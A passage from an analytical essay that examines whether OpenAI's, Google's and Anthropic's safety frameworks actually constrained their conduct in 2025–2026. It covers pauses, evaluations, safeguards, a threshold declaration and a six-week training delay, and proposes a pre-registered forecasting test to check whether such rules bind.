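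He and other critics also thought the breach met the framework's "Critical" threshold. OpenAI promises to halt development of a model that reaches this threshold until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Johnston conceded that the wording left room for dispute. One route to the threshold requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack qualified. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report.

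On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a different model, Astra. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

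OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The dates help to show which steps the framework could have caused. On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause as if it were over, so the pause must have begun by 4 August, before the company had reached its formal conclusion about Astra. That conclusion therefore can't have started the pause. The Hugging Face breach is a better explanation, because OpenAI restricted its research systems immediately afterwards.

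There is a better case that the framework prompted a measure OpenAI took after the finding. Once OpenAI had decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended its monitoring from training and testing to every use of the model with tools. The framework didn't clearly require even this, because its prescribed response to a Critical model is to halt development until the company has specified a suitable standard. OpenAI continued the Astra work that met its new security rules. That would comply with the framework if those rules were the missing Critical standard, but OpenAI didn't say so in either announcement. It had also found only that it could not rule out a Critical capability, though it had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High on the same basis.

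### Google's Deep Think update

The dispute over Google is about testing rather than safeguards. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. Gallagher points out that Google promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

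Google first told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied to it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) had covered dangerous capabilities in four areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

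That reply could be a complete defence, because the passage Gallagher quotes is a promise to evaluate, which a company can keep without publishing the results. Comparing 84.6% with 31.1% also exaggerates the size of the update, because Deep Think uses more computing power per question than the ordinary model. The fairer comparison is with the previous Deep Think, for which Google had reported 45.1%. A rise of almost 40 points still looks material, though a higher score on puzzles about coloured grids doesn't show whether a model has become better at helping someone make a weapon.

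A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, a new model with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this model, which would mean that customers used an unannounced model for a week while Google pointed to tests of the previous one. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) describes the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's "technical foundation", which fits that suspicion. But Google could also have used techniques from Deep Think to build a separate model.

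If Gallagher is right about the model, Google may still have tested it in time. Companies usually finish much of their testing before publishing a model card, so the results may have existed on 12 February. The lack of published evaluations is only weak evidence of a breach. Suppose the probability of seeing no published evaluations is 90% if Google skipped the tests and 50% if it ran them privately. A 50% prior probability of a breach would then rise only to 64%. Google could settle the matter by disclosing which version it tested and when, information that a public register would contain.

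Whether Google ran the tests or skipped them, this case provides no evidence that the framework binds. If Google ran them, they may have caused no delay, and if it skipped them, it broke its promise without visible consequences.

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Alleged breaches get attention because critics look for them. Researchers should be just as careful in examining a company's precautions that hurt its business, since the company has as much reason to publicize these as critics have to publicize breaches.

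The best example of Anthropic's policy binding is from May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. These included filters to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for these safeguards, but it could no longer rule that out, and its policy at the time required it to treat such a model as if it had.

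So the written policy required this act, and the rule predated the model. Anthropic also had to build the filters, run them on customers' requests and accept that they would sometimes block harmless questions. Anthropic later said that the policy had led it to develop the filters, which is relevant evidence, although it comes from an interested party.

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic would have added filters even without its policy. OpenAI introduced comparable safeguards two months later with ChatGPT agent, the first system it treated as High for biological risk. This is only weak evidence that any large developer would have added them by then, because OpenAI also had a framework requiring safeguards. A developer with an equally capable model and no such framework would be a more useful comparison.

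Anthropic has never said publicly when it would have released Claude Opus 4 without the safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards delayed the launch. Anthropic also loosened its security standard eight days before the launch. The evidence that the policy changed the product is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changed the release date or the company's security.

### Restricted models

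In 2026 companies began to withhold some of their most capable models from the general public. One of these was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and Amodei has written that it showed that frontier models "pose very real risks to cybersecurity". Anthropic now offers its newest model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2.

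Restricting a model costs a company sales, though perhaps not many if most customers are satisfied with the filtered version. Large clients may also like having to apply for access. A company whose model helped criminals attack a bank could face lawsuits or a government ban, so it has good reasons for caution even without a policy.

In November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), which announced the pause, describes the company's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral". If this is accurate, the pause fails the hoop test. It is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety, but not that its Responsible Scaling Policy made it do so.

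### Declaring a threshold

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The policy did constrain the company here, because Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress to meet the threshold. Once it expected a doubling, it could not honestly deny that it had met the threshold.

The declaration itself put little burden on Anthropic, because the policy does not require a halt in response. One planned response is what Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", in which it records all critical AI development and uses AI to look for threats from both staff and models. That could be expensive, but Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Outsiders will learn more from what the company does next, such as when the full monitoring starts and whether any project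 has to wait for it.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold because it wanted to avoid lawsuits from investors. It was nine days away from selling shares to the public, and a company that leaves an important fact out of its prospectus risks being sued. Zinner compared three versions of the filing. In the second, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the third it declared that it had. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

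The declaration appeared only in a prospectus, which is easier to explain if lawyers insisted on it. If the safety policy alone had prompted it, Anthropic would probably have posted a notice on the policy page. METR had also published its estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up five days before the declaration, which would have made it awkward for Anthropic to say nothing. The declaration may still have been sincere. The day before it, Anthropic had published its view that Mythos 5.2 did not itself meet the threshold, which is consistent with a declaration based on future models.

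### The six-week delay

Later that month Anthropic made a more expensive decision, moving the start of pretraining, the first long stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" for these models. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

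Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the delay. Since February, the policy has required one only in two situations, which depend on what competitors are doing, and Amodei cited neither. He described a standard that the company had recently chosen for itself. Anthropic could have made the same decision for the same reasons if it had deleted the policy in October, so the delay shows that the company was willing to accept a disadvantage but does not show that the policy binds it.

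Some readers also doubted that the pause was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as part of its normal cycle. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the pause as cover to race ahead, someone at the company would probably reveal it. A training schedule from before November would be better evidence than either argument.

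Other facts make the ordinary-schedule explanation less likely. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. A company only waiting for its next training slot would have little reason to reassign them. The decision was also a surprise. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the company's prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

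Outside pressure remains a serious rival explanation. More than 100 protesters had gathered at Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. Amodei had also argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that developers must slow progress, so starting an even larger model on schedule might have embarrassed him. The jump in Anthropic's share price on the day of the announcement doesn't help separate these motives, because investors had other news to react to.

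Anthropic delayed one training run for six weeks but did not stop its other research. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could improve safety much less than it sets Anthropic back. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an AI Futures Project forecast that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

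The forecasters expect a less conspicuous promise in the same essay to have more effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop the next. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, as Lifland did, so their figure is not an independent check.

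The 14-day wait is also easier to test than the promise to extend the training delay. It has a trigger and a length, and the evaluators working inside Anthropic could confirm when it began and ended. The promise has no published standard or deadline, so Anthropic could start training in January and nobody outside would know whether it had met its own conditions.

### A test to register before the next release

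In all these cases, researchers chose the explanations and judged the evidence after they knew what had happened, which makes it easy to find a story that fits. An outsider can avoid this by registering a prediction in a dated public archive before a company's next major release. OpenAI's disputed rule on misalignment safeguards would be a good subject because the company has explained how it reads the rule.

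| Part of the test | What the outsider registers |
|---|---|
| Rule | OpenAI needs High-standard misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability and long-range autonomy |
| Trigger | OpenAI rates its next major model High or Critical for cybersecurity and does not rule out long-range autonomy |
| Predicted action if the rule binds | OpenAI holds back internal use until the safeguards are ready, and releases the model at least 14 days after the forecast date |
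| Dates | Forecast of the release date fixed on 15 December 2026; result judged on release day; no result if OpenAI releases no such model by 30 June 2027 |
| Evidence that counts | A saved copy of the framework; dates in the system card; confirmation from an outside evaluator |
| Result if the rule is slack | The safeguards were already running when the model met the trigger, and the release is less than 14 days late |
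| Result if OpenAI breaks or rewrites the rule | Large-scale internal use starts without the safeguards, or OpenAI loosens the rule after 15 December |

The forecast date could be the median of predictions on a public forecasting site. This is an imperfect substitute for the date OpenAI would have chosen without the rule, because forecasters may already expect the safeguards to take time, and the test would then miss part of the delay. Models can also be late for reasons unrelated to the rule, so the outsider should also record how far OpenAI's less capable models miss their forecast dates.

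The outsider should also register the probabilities. Suppose the predicted action has a probability of 0.5 if the rule binds and 0.2 if it is slack. Starting from a 50% chance that the rule binds, the probability rises to 71% if the action happens and falls to 38% if it doesn't. Neither result would settle the question, but if the outsider ran the test on three releases and the action happened in two, the odds that the rule binds would be 2.5 × 2.5 × 0.625, or about 3.9 to one. That is a probability of 80%, provided that the three results are independent and OpenAI keeps the same rule throughout.
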